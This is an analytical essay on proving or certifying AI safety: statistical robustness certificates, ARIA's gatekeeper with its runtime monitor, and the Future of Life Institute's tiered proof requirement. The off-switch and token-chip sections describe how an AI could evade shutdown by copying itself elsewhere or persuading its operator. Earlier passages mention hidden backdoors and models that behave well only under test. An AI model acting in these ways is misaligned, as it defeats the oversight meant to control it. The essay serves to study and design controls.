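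### A proposed statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate that deals with likely disturbances instead of the worst possible one. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, that the system must tolerate. The developer must then show that the system's failure rate is below that limit.

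To do this, the developer takes an image that the network classifies correctly and adds random disturbances to it. For each disturbed copy, a program called RoMA, which Levy helped develop, records the network's highest score for any wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a bell curve and, if they don't, tries to transform them so that they do. It then uses the curve to estimate how often the score would cross a danger threshold. A second program, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

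The bell curve lets the developer estimate failure rates much lower than testing could measure. Suppose the wrong-answer scores average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network fails if the score exceeds 0.5. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a bell curve puts only about one value in a billion beyond it. A few thousand samples with no failures among them could therefore produce an estimated failure rate of one in a billion.

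However, this estimate depends entirely on the far end of the curve, where there are no samples. Scores can look like a bell curve near the average and still reach dangerous values much more often than one in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow region of catastrophic failures. They also report that the scores often fail the bell-curve test when a language model's input contains typing errors. One of their remedies is to narrow the range of disturbances until the scores pass. The certificate would then cover only that narrower range, which may not include the conditions that matter most.

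Levy and Perl cite tests in which RoMA's estimates for the ACAS Xu networks were within 1% of exact results and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. In a test with typing errors, RoMA estimated that a model was robust to 93.94% of them, when the true figure was 93.84%. This is accurate enough for many purposes, but the overestimate of 0.1 percentage points is a million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

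The margin for sampling error causes another problem. To be 99% confident that the true average is at most t above the measured one, gRoMA's formula requires

n = ln 100 / (2t²)

images. A margin of 1% takes about 23,000 images, which is feasible. A margin of one in a billion takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl concede that the formula is very conservative, but even the rule of three calls for billions of images.

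Their case study is an automatic emergency brake with a target of one failure per billion hours. They divide this "risk budget" among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, and weight each by how often it occurs. This is a sensible way to turn a general target into specific tests. But they describe it as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for any braking system.

The procedure also wouldn't show that the target is met. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a limit per hour is far stricter than the same limit per image. The calculation starts only from images the network already classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians the network misses in perfect conditions. At best, the certificate shows that random disturbances of the chosen kinds rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one.

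The certificate also assumes that future images will resemble those in the test, so the certified failure rate no longer holds if conditions change materially. Levy and Perl would therefore add a runtime monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions and triggers a safe manoeuvre, and require a new certificate after any material update. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so the provider would need separate evidence for Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

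The proposal has a practical advantage over self-assessment because an authority could check the provider's claim by repeating the test. The authority would need to be able to run the model, but would not need to see its parameters.

*Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the Act's duties into smaller requirements and assigns each one a document check or a test. For Article 15, the checks include exposing the system to extreme conditions, deliberately causing faults, hiring people to attack it, and confirming that a human can take over, but they don't include a formal proof. They cover much more of the system than a certificate about disturbed images does, including its databases and backup components. However, an assessor could complete every check without learning how often the system fails.

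### Who should set the acceptable failure rate

Someone has to decide how many failures are acceptable, regardless of whether the evidence is a proof, a statistical bound or a set of tests. Levy and Perl want a public authority to make that decision openly and in advance, and argue that society already makes this kind of decision when it sets speed limits. They report that no major jurisdiction has done so for AI.

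Teichmann defends the Act's vague wording because "appropriate" lets an authority demand more from a system that prioritises emergency patients than from one that screens CVs, and raise its demands as technology improves. A single failure rate for all high-risk systems would make little sense, since one error in a thousand might be excellent for grading essays but terrible for controlling an electricity grid. A fixed limit could also discourage a provider from making its system any safer after reaching it.

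But flexible wording helps only if someone other than the provider eventually decides what is appropriate. A company that assesses its own hiring system can choose the metric, the threshold and the test data, and an authority may not review these choices until something goes wrong. Nolte and colleagues want standards and Commission guidelines to explain how to measure accuracy, robustness and consistency. This would still allow requirements to be proportionate, but would make it harder for a provider to choose an easy test.

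For narrow tasks, a standard could also set the failure rate. Experts could probably agree on a metric and a limit for a medical device that detects one disease, and the provider could then choose whether to show by proof or by testing that the device meets the limit. Letting a standards committee decide how much discrimination is acceptable in hiring would be much harder to justify, because that is a political decision that more precise measurement wouldn't settle.

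## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme and its gatekeeper design

A robustness certificate can show how often glare would change an automatic brake's decision, but not how often the car would hit someone. To prove something about harm, a developer needs a mathematical description of both the system and the world it acts in. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI to find out whether advanced AI could have such guarantees.

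### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the theory behind the programme. David Dalrymple was its first director, and his 16 co-authors include Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex. In their framework, a guarantee needs three parts:

- a world model, which predicts what would happen as a result of the AI system's outputs
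- a safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't

A limit of 5 units an hour on an insulin pump's dose concerns only the pump's output. Proving an outcome, such as that the patient's glucose never falls dangerously low, requires a model of how the patient's body responds to insulin, meals and exercise.

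Besides proofs and proven bounds, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimated bound if more computing brings it closer to the correct value.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing alone inadequate for dangerous systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A model could also contain a hidden backdoor that testers have practically no chance of finding, or behave well only when it detects a test. They compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about 25% of bridges collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut that rate to less than 0.4%. The comparison is encouraging for systems that obey known physics, but there is no similar theory of how people respond to a chatbot's advice.

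They want developers of systems above some threshold of risk or capability to bear the burden of showing that those systems are safe. They don't set the threshold, but they expect world models to become necessary for strong guarantees about AI that substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or begins to act autonomously. A regulator could then set a maximum frequency for accidents of each size, ideally after public deliberation.

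Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Their "verifier" includes ordinary testing at the lower grades:

| Grade | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | People's intuitive judgments | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, compared with some that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
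| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proven link to the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the property holds in every possible world | Written by AI in parts that people have audited | Automated search that also uses the system's internal state |
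| 6 | – | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

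"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at grade 8 or above for a strong guarantee. However, a grade 10 proof about a grade 1 simulator is only as trustworthy as the simulator. A modest claim can also earn a high grade. The proof that the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a certain region would probably get a high grade of 5 for its world model, because it holds whatever the other aircraft does next, but for the same reason it doesn't show that the two aircraft miss each other.

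### How the gatekeeper works

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, proposed to put these parts together in a "gatekeeper" that controls what an AI system may do:

1. Experts write a world model and a specification in a formal language, with help from AI, and other people audit them.
2. A powerful AI model trains a smaller neural network, the controller, to do the job. It also searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and writes the result down as a certificate.
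3. A small checking program accepts or rejects the certificate. If it rejects the certificate, the AI model has to try again.
4. An accepted controller starts work. A runtime monitor compares sensor readings with what the world model allows, and a backup controller takes over if they don't match.

Nobody has to trust the powerful AI model, because a certificate, like seL4's proof, is easy to check. For example, finding that 8,051 isn't a prime number takes some work, but anyone can check the certificate "83 × 97" in a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, which engineers can verify separately. People still have to judge the world model and the specification.

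Dalrymple's example of a specification limits the probability that a controller harms someone who would have been unhurt if it had done nothing. It therefore doesn't count accidents that would have happened anyway. But a controller that never does anything would satisfy this specification, so the developer also has to require good performance.

Some certificates would fall short of proof. After early feedback, Dalrymple widened the plan to include verifiers at grade 7, one grade below the minimum he and his colleagues set for a strong guarantee.

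### An example from the electricity grid

Electricity grids were among the first uses Dalrymple suggested. A grid has to match supply and demand continuously. In Europe, its frequency should stay close to 50 hertz. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and if it falls too far, people lose power.

Suppose a company owns batteries that can deliver 1,600 megawatts. It wants a neural network to decide every five minutes how much energy to buy or sell, using up to 600 megawatts and leaving the other 1,000 for emergencies. The specification is that the grid's frequency has at most a one in 100,000 chance of dropping below 49.5 hertz over the next hour.

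The world model contains 20 power stations that produce up to 1,000 megawatts each. Each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour, independently of the others. Losing 1,000 megawatts makes the frequency fall by 0.2 hertz per second until something replaces the missing power. Other power stations can do so after 15 minutes. In the meantime, a simple emergency system draws on the batteries, reaching full power within 0.7 seconds of the frequency falling below 49.7 hertz. (A real model would also need demand, the weather and the power lines.)

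The certificate has to establish three things:

- **The emergency system is fast enough for one failure.** In 0.7 seconds, the frequency falls by another 0.14 hertz, to 49.56, which is above the limit.
- **The batteries never run too low.** Supplying 1,000 megawatts for 15 minutes takes 250 megawatt-hours. The network can sell at most 50 megawatt-hours in five minutes, so it is enough to prove that it sells nothing when the batteries hold less than 300. A verifier can check this in the same way as the properties of the ACAS Xu networks.
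- **Two failures in the same hour are rare enough.** There are 190 pairs of power stations, and each pair has a one in 100 million chance of failing together. The total is about two in a million, well below the limit of ten in a million.

The controller therefore passes. But the limit is weaker than it sounds, because a one in 100,000 chance every hour adds up to about 8% a year.

Suppose wind farms replace some of the heavy spinning turbines that slow a fall in frequency. After a power station fails, the monitor records a fall of 0.3 hertz per second. At that rate, the frequency would drop to 49.49 hertz before the emergency system reached full power. The world model is wrong, so the monitor disconnects the neural network. The backup controller stops trading and limits every power station to 900 megawatts, which would keep the frequency just above 49.5 hertz after the next failure. But the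 monitor detected the error only because a power station failed, and that failure may already have pushed the frequency below the limit.

A storm would cause a different problem because it would make several power stations more likely to fail at once. If it raised the chance of two failures to one in 1,000, the true risk would be 100 times the limit, even though the certificate would still be mathematically correct. The company would have to switch to the backup when it received a storm warning.

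The emergency system's deadline comes from a real rule. According to *GridPilot* (2026), companies that sell fast reserves to the Nordic grid must deliver them in full within 700 milliseconds of the frequency falling below 49.7 hertz. GridPilot, which is not an ARIA project, helps AI data centres do this by reducing their chips' power. A small program looks up the required reduction in a precomputed table, bypassing the slower software that makes predictions. In 90 trials, the chips typically got close to their new power level in 97 milliseconds. A gatekeeper would still have to treat this speed as an assumption, because it has been measured but not proved.

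### What the gatekeeper rules out

Dalrymple wanted to start in areas that scientists already understand and can measure, and whose behavior doesn't depend too sensitively on small details. Each area also needed an existing way of doing the job, so that people could tell whether the AI system was an improvement. Electricity grids meet these conditions, as do many supply chains and some medical devices.

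The output must also have a form that the verifier can connect to the world model, such as a schedule for charging batteries. A chatbot's answers don't have such a form. For example, whether medical advice causes harm depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring an AI system never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

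ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for proposals for the programme's machine-learning work, described a secure facility where contained frontier AI would produce narrower applications with guarantees. People would use a battery controller, for example, but never talk to the model that built it. The design would exclude open-ended conversation and AI agents that browse the web, send emails or use a computer freely, which are among the main reasons people use AI today.

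Dalrymple expected this to be expensive. His thesis includes a simple model in which two competitors each choose between ordinary AI and AI with guarantees. He hoped to convince them that guarantees could make powerful AI safe to release within 15 years, and that the restricted systems would provide more than 5% of unrestricted AI's value in the meantime. In his scenario for a successful programme, the restricted systems provide about 17% of that value during a 10-year wait. These figures are assumptions rather than forecasts, but the programme's founder was planning to forgo most of AI's economic value for a decade. A company would be unlikely to accept such a loss unless its competitors did too, which is why he wanted an international consensus.

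The design makes updates easier. The company can replace the powerful AI model at any time, because the checker applies the same test to every certificate. A new controller needs a new certificate but can often use the old world model and specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this reuse to spread the effort of building them over many systems, whereas a developer who relies on testing has to repeat a thorough set of tests for each new system.

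### Can anyone validate a model of society?

Engineers can check a model of a power grid against physics and years of records. The main objection to the framework is that nobody can do the same for harms that involve people and society. If an AI system advises a government on taxes, the effects depend on how companies, workers and voters react, and the advice may change the behavior the model is based on. Dalrymple and colleagues note, as a small example, that drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars once they get used to them, which would make earlier safety data misleading.

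They reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001, this is 99% after 10 steps but only 37% after 1,000. The formula shows how quickly doubts about a model weaken a guarantee, but using it requires knowing ε. For tax advice, that is about as hard as knowing whether the model is right.

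A developer can also make the world model conservative. The model then includes everything a person might do, rather than a prediction of what they will do, and the verifier has to prove that the system is safe in every case. RSS treats other drivers this way, within limits on how hard they can brake. This is practical because a nearby car can move in only a few ways. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer could do almost anything, so hardly any answer would be provably safe. If the developer excludes unlikely reactions to let useful answers through, the guarantee depends on the developer's judgment of how people are likely to react.

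Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could make complicated plans that work, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a good reply to the claim that the world is too chaotic to model at all, but it doesn't show that people could understand or check such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior can be both interpretable and highly accurate. An AI system can also do serious harm by accident, without predicting anything well.

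Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This would help regulators, who could challenge, for example, the assumption that power stations fail independently. But a safety case can also state its assumptions, and writing assumptions as mathematics doesn't make the resulting probability reliable if some of the numbers are guesses.

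The framework is more convincing when its guarantees are narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. Neither guarantee requires a model of society. The synthesiser's guarantee would cover only the pathogens on a list, which biologists would have to keep complete.

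### Bengio's probabilistic guardrails

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed a way to get probability bounds without a handwritten world model. An AI system would learn many possible theories of the world from data and use all of them to judge whether an action is too risky. If D is the data and T is a theory, the estimated risk is

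P(harm | action, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(harm | action, T)

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose there are three:

| Theory | Probability that it is right | Probability of harm if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9% | 0.1% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

A system that used only theory A would put the risk at 0.01%. The sum is about 0.52%, roughly 50 times as much, and nearly all of it comes from theory C. With a limit of 0.1%, the guardrail would block the action. A more cautious guardrail could use the highest risk estimate from any theory with at least a 1% chance of being right, which here is 50%.

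This addresses a common failure of learned models, being confidently wrong in new situations. It might also extend to areas where nobody could write a world model by hand. But there are far too many theories to calculate the sum exactly, so Bengio's approach trains a neural network to estimate the probabilities. The estimates approach the correct values as the network gets larger and trains for longer, but the developer may not know how far off they are when the system has to act. Dalrymple and colleagues rate methods that are only eventually correct at 6 or 7 for verification, below their standard for a strong guarantee.

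The bound also fails if none of the theories is close to the truth. In the example, if the data had led the network to leave out theory C, the estimated risk would have been about 0.02%, and the guardrail would have allowed the action. The approach reduces the work of writing a world model, but people still need some reason to believe the system has included the right possibilities.

### From electricity grids to cybersecurity

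The programme started in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, many of them on mathematical languages for describing uncertain systems. Nine more teams worked on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The call for these teams, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £5.4 million for a first phase and planned a second phase of more than £8 million. The most ambitious goal was for an organisation such as a grid operator to be using the technology in practice by 2028.

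In June 2025, ARIA also offered £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning parts of the gatekeeper, but it announced in November that it had cancelled this strand. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have found no suitable team. His first reason makes sense for finding proofs, which general AI models have become good at. But the organisation would also have combined the parts into a complete workflow, and better AI models don't do that by themselves.

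ARIA then dropped the second phase of applications as well. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, explains that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Open availability undermines the gatekeeper as a defence for society, because a gatekeeper restricts only the AI system behind it. Even if a grid operator's controller were provably safe, someone else could use a public model to attack the grid.

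Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple, who became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "less likely". The £18 million has gone to tools that help people and AI write and check proofs. The programme now aims first to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, using the same combination of controller, monitor and backup.

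Proofs about software avoid much of the dispute about world models. An attacker on a network can only send data, so a proof that covers every possible message doesn't need to predict what the attacker will do. ARIA's new call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), excludes attacks that trick people or tamper with the software supply chain. It estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, so most of the cost comes from attacks that the proofs don't cover.

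There is also better evidence that proofs work for software. As Ammann notes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), expert attackers failed to break the formally verified flight-control software that an American programme built between 2012 and 2017, including software for a manned helicopter. ARIA's 2024 call left out verified software because experts already considered it possible and valuable. The new focus is therefore more likely to succeed, but its success would provide less evidence about whether a gatekeeper can work in the physical world.

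So far, ARIA has reported preparatory work but no working gatekeeper. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products. The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence against the design, because ARIA cancelled the phase meant to produce one.

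ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects and given them £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In the call, ARIA planned eight-week cycles in which a team builds and verifies a component, and independent experts then spend a week trying to break it.

Before relying on such a proof, a regulator would also need good reason to believe that it applies to the product on sale and not to some other version. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, along with how a company could let outsiders check a proof without revealing its secrets.

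## The Future of Life Institute's proposal to require formal proof for general AI

ARIA could fund research on guarantees, but it couldn't require anyone to provide them. In *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposes a law that would. Before releasing an AI system that is autonomous, general and highly capable, a company would need a formal proof that people can control it.

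### How the tiers work

The institute grades AI systems by three characteristics. A system is strong in autonomy if it can perform tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. It is strong in generality if it has many uses, handles tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and learns new ones well. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. (A general system has to match them across a broad range of tasks.) The tier depends mainly on how many of the three a system has:

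| Tier | Systems | The institute's examples | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | – | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | GPT-3; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Nothing | Safety audits, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave |
| 2 | Strong in two | OpenAI's o3 | Registration with a national authority | An approved assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
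| 3 | Strong in all three | – | Approval of a safety and security plan | Certified formal verification that the system meets required specifications |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ calculations to train, or 10²⁰ per second to run | – | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Tier 2 requires a quantitative guarantee and Tier 3 a formal one. The Tier 3 specifications must cover cybersecurity, controllability, robustness to malicious use, and an off-switch that nobody can remove. The company must also prove that the system will never resist being turned off. The Tier 4 cap on computing power applies regardless of the system's capabilities and remains until countries agree to lift it.

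The authorities have to examine any system in Tier 1 or above in every country where people can use it. Publishing a model's parameters lets people use it anywhere, so the model would need almost 200 sets of audits. Read strictly, this rule would end open release even for a model as weak as GPT-3.

The definitions also produce odd results for game-playing programs. The institute lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns to play games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in Tier 2 with o3, so Google would have to register it and put an upper bound on its risk of causing major harm. A chess app that beats grandmasters falls into Tier 1 and would need a safety audit. Legislators could probably fix this by exempting systems that can't do much damage.

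### Where current AI agents fall

When the institute wrote the proposal, it considered o3 general and intelligent but not autonomous. Today's coding agents are strong in all three respects. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave several of them up to 90 minutes to complete multi-file software projects. The agents edited files, ran commands and wrote mathematical proofs without human help. The models behind them are more capable than o3 and at least as general, so the agents clearly belong in Tier 3.

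A country that adopted the proposal would therefore have to take these agents off the market until their developers produced a proof, which no developer has done. A company would need official approval of its safety plan before training a comparable system.

The company could keep selling the same model as a chatbot in Tier 2 only if it could bound the risk of major harm. Bounding that risk would also be very hard, because the harm depends on what millions of people do with the chatbot's answers. A strict authority might reject every general chatbot now in use.

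The line between Tiers 2 and 3 is also easy to cross. A short program can turn a chatbot into an agent by running the model's answers as commands and sending back the results. A regulator would therefore have to control what customers build around a model as well as what the developer sells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues against relying on AI tools that don't act on their own, because they are unstable in this way and would lose out to more autonomous competitors.

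### Where the idea comes from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that developers should bear the burden of proof. He wants regulators to define "red lines" that no AI system may cross, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers, and to require developers to show that their systems won't cross them. Nearly everyone agrees that these examples are unacceptable, and it is fairly easy to tell when a system has done one of them. In Russell's view, a developer that can't predict whether its system will break into other computers doesn't understand the system well enough to sell it, and this is a reason to hold back the system, not to relax the rule. His argument leaves open what evidence would be good enough, so a convincing safety case might suffice.

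Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the institute, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that only formal proof is enough to ensure that general AI is safe. They expect advanced AI to find weaknesses that human testers miss, but no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. People wouldn't have to understand the proof or trust the AI system that found it, because a small program can check it, as in ARIA's gatekeeper.

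The proposal also claims that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety must exist. A computer has a finite number of possible states, so if no proof of a property exists, some sequence of events must violate it, and a hostile AI system may find that sequence. This argument holds for a completely described computer, but the proof could be too long to find or store. The number of possible states of a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2.6 billion digits. The argument also doesn't extend to the physical world, which nobody has described completely.

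Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder of the institute, calls for quantitative guarantees that limit what autonomous systems can do in "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He wants humanity not to build systems with all three characteristics, at least for now, whereas the proposal would allow them with a proof.

### The designs it would favour

**Turning learned knowledge into code.** Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful AI systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of networks look too messy to verify. They would use networks only for learning. Training works well on a network because a small change in a parameter usually causes a small change in the error, so the training program can work out what to adjust next. A search through all possible Python programs has no such guide. After training, though, ordinary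 code might do the network's calculation equally well.

A network might learn from videos to predict how far a thrown ball will fly. Researchers could examine its parameters and find that it has in effect learned the formula v²·sin(2θ)/g, where v is the speed, θ the angle and g the strength of gravity. They could then replace the network with one line of code and easily prove, for example, that no prediction exceeds v²/g.

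An AI model could write such code itself, as a physicist writes down a law, or a second AI model could extract it from the first one's parameters. The second method relies on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that the first method may need a model as capable as the ones they want to control. They don't expect the resulting code to perform worse than the network.

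That seems too optimistic. A ball's flight has a short formula, but there may be none for spotting pedestrians or translating poetry. If the code needs a trillion numbers to do as well as the network, it won't be any easier to verify.

**Wrappers and "provable contracts".** A developer can also leave the network as it is and verify a small wrapper program around it. Suppose a bank's AI agent may send payments, but a wrapper blocks any payment over $1,000 unless an employee approves it. As with an aircraft's runtime monitor, the developer doesn't have to prove anything about the network. But the specification has to be right. If it limits only the size of each payment, the agent can send a hundred payments of $900 without approval.

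Omohundro's idea of provable contracts extends such wrappers to physical machines. Secure hardware checks that a proposed action meets formal conditions before the machine carries it out. Many of these conditions can be simple. For a DNA synthesiser, Omohundro suggests a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The machine would make only those sequences, so nobody would have to calculate what a new sequence does to the human body.

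The contract for an off-switch is similar. Tegmark and Omohundro describe AI chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running, an idea they credit to Aguirre. If each token lasts an hour and a regulator stops issuing them, every chip that depends on them stops within an hour, whatever the AI system's goals. This mechanism is much easier to specify than a system that never resists shutdown. The system could still copy itself to chips without the mechanism or persuade the regulator to keep issuing tokens.

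**Systems made of limited parts.** Aguirre proposes combining AI components with ordinary software in ways that people can monitor. Some components could be black boxes, but none would come close to general AI on its own. This would help if engineers could state exactly what passes between the parts. But a planner, a programmer and a program that runs commands together make an autonomous agent, even though each may be limited. Tiers apply to the whole system under the proposal, so an authority could still put the combination in Tier 3.

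A company's cheapest response may be to make its products less capable by dropping one of the three characteristics. It could require a person to approve each step, or sell separate tools for accounting, chemistry and travel instead of one general agent. Either change could make the products safer, but human approval could also be a formality, because someone who has to approve 200 steps an hour will soon stop reading them. The proposal doesn't define how much oversight is "significant" or whether a narrow product built on a general model counts as narrow.

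### AI-written proofs and verified code

Proving the seL4 microkernel correct took about 20 person-years. A general requirement for proof would be impractical if proofs took that much labor, so the proposal depends on AI doing most of the work. The institute correctly predicted in 2025 that AI would soon transform the writing of code and proofs.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested how well AI models write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a given specification. They collected 12,504 specifications in three programming languages and ran the models on the 10,868 that passed quality checks. The models usually got five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in many steps of a proof,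 while Lean leaves more of them to whoever writes the proof. Most of the Lean tasks also came from a collection not used for the other two languages.

In an older test, DafnyBench, models only have to add missing hints to a program so that the verifier can prove it correct. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 68% in the original study to 89% for the strongest single model. Together, the models solved about 96%.

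Ye and colleagues set a much harder task. They took 43 real software projects, with 2,705 fixed specifications in Lean, and asked agents to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extra time to reason, proved 87.3% of the specifications, including every specification in 27 projects. With the default amount of reasoning, the same model completed two projects. No agent completed any of ten other projects, mostly because the proofs depended on facts about the whole project that an agent had to discover and prove first. More recent models would probably do better.

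In five cases, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one. It then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original algorithms. The new code was correct but less efficient. Engineers made a similar trade when they designed seL4, and developers under a proof requirement would probably do so often.

AI has advanced even further in mathematics. In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in *Provably Safe AI* that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs within about two years. Bursuc and colleagues report that the AI system Seed-Prover, working with a geometry program, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By late 2026, AI had passed the forecast level. Finding a proof is therefore no longer the main obstacle for many well-stated problems.

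### Specifying an off-switch

Unlike an Olympiad problem, the property "the system never resists being turned off" isn't precisely stated. There are several ways to make it precise, and they all have problems.

The specification could be about the computer: "When the operator sends the stop signal, the processor stops running the model within one second." Engineers could prove this for a simple enough processor and operating system, probably with a lot of help from AI. But a model would satisfy this specification even if it had already copied itself to another data centre or talked the operator out of sending the signal.

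A broader specification would be "No action by the system makes the operator less likely to turn it off." This rules out persuasion, but also useful work. If an AI system fixes a serious fault in a hospital's computers, the hospital becomes less likely to turn it off. Someone would have to separate legitimate ways of influencing the operator from illegitimate ones, and then write a mathematical model of how the operator decides.

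The specification could instead cover the system's goals, for example by ruling out a goal of continuing to run. Nobody knows how to translate this into a statement about a network's parameters.

Even with a good specification, the developer would need to prove that a trained network meets it, and large language models are far beyond what today's verifiers can handle. Better AI provers will help search for a proof, but they can't find one if the property is false. "Robustness to malicious use" is almost certainly false of current models, because people keep finding ways around their safety training, so a perfect verifier would return another counterexample.

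### What undecidability rules out

Some critics think the project is mathematically impossible. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, argues that no program can reliably determine whether any given AI system will harm people. The argument builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually finish.

Suppose someone had a perfect harm detector. For any harmless program P, they could write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if P finishes, so the detector's answer would reveal whether P finishes. Since no program can determine this for every P, a perfect harm detector can't exist.

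*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, objects to popular accounts of that paper as a refutation of safe AI design. If those accounts were right, the established field of formal verification would be largely pointless too. The paper's theorem rules out a single detector that works on every possible program, but a regulator doesn't need one. The developer can design one program so that a proof is possible, and submit the proof with it. The regulator's checker rejects anything that lacks a valid proof. It will reject some safe programs, but it never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

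Panigrahy and Sharan prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that an accurate AI system that people trust to be accurate can't always match human reasoning. They define a system as accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer.

An accurate AI system can be unable to state a fact that a person can correctly state. For example, a contrived program could query the system about whether the program itself will ever finish, then run forever if the answer is "yes" and stop if the answer is "no" or there is no answer. Either answer would be false, so an accurate system has to decline, and the program stops. A person who trusts the system can work this out and correctly say that the program finishes. This limit is real, but it matters little to a regulator, who would be happy with a system that sometimes declines to answer.

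### Compact proofs from interpretability

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This takes about 17 million runs for a network that reads four numbers, each with 64 possible values, and is impossible for a prompt of even 50 words. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. For example, if researchers know that a network finds the largest number in a list by giving larger numbers more attention, they can bound its errors for many lists at once.

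In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tried using interpretability to prove the accuracy of transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. They compared 102 ways of constructing a proof on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of the model, and the more faithful that understanding was, the higher the accuracy they could prove. These results support the hope that interpretability can lead to proofs.

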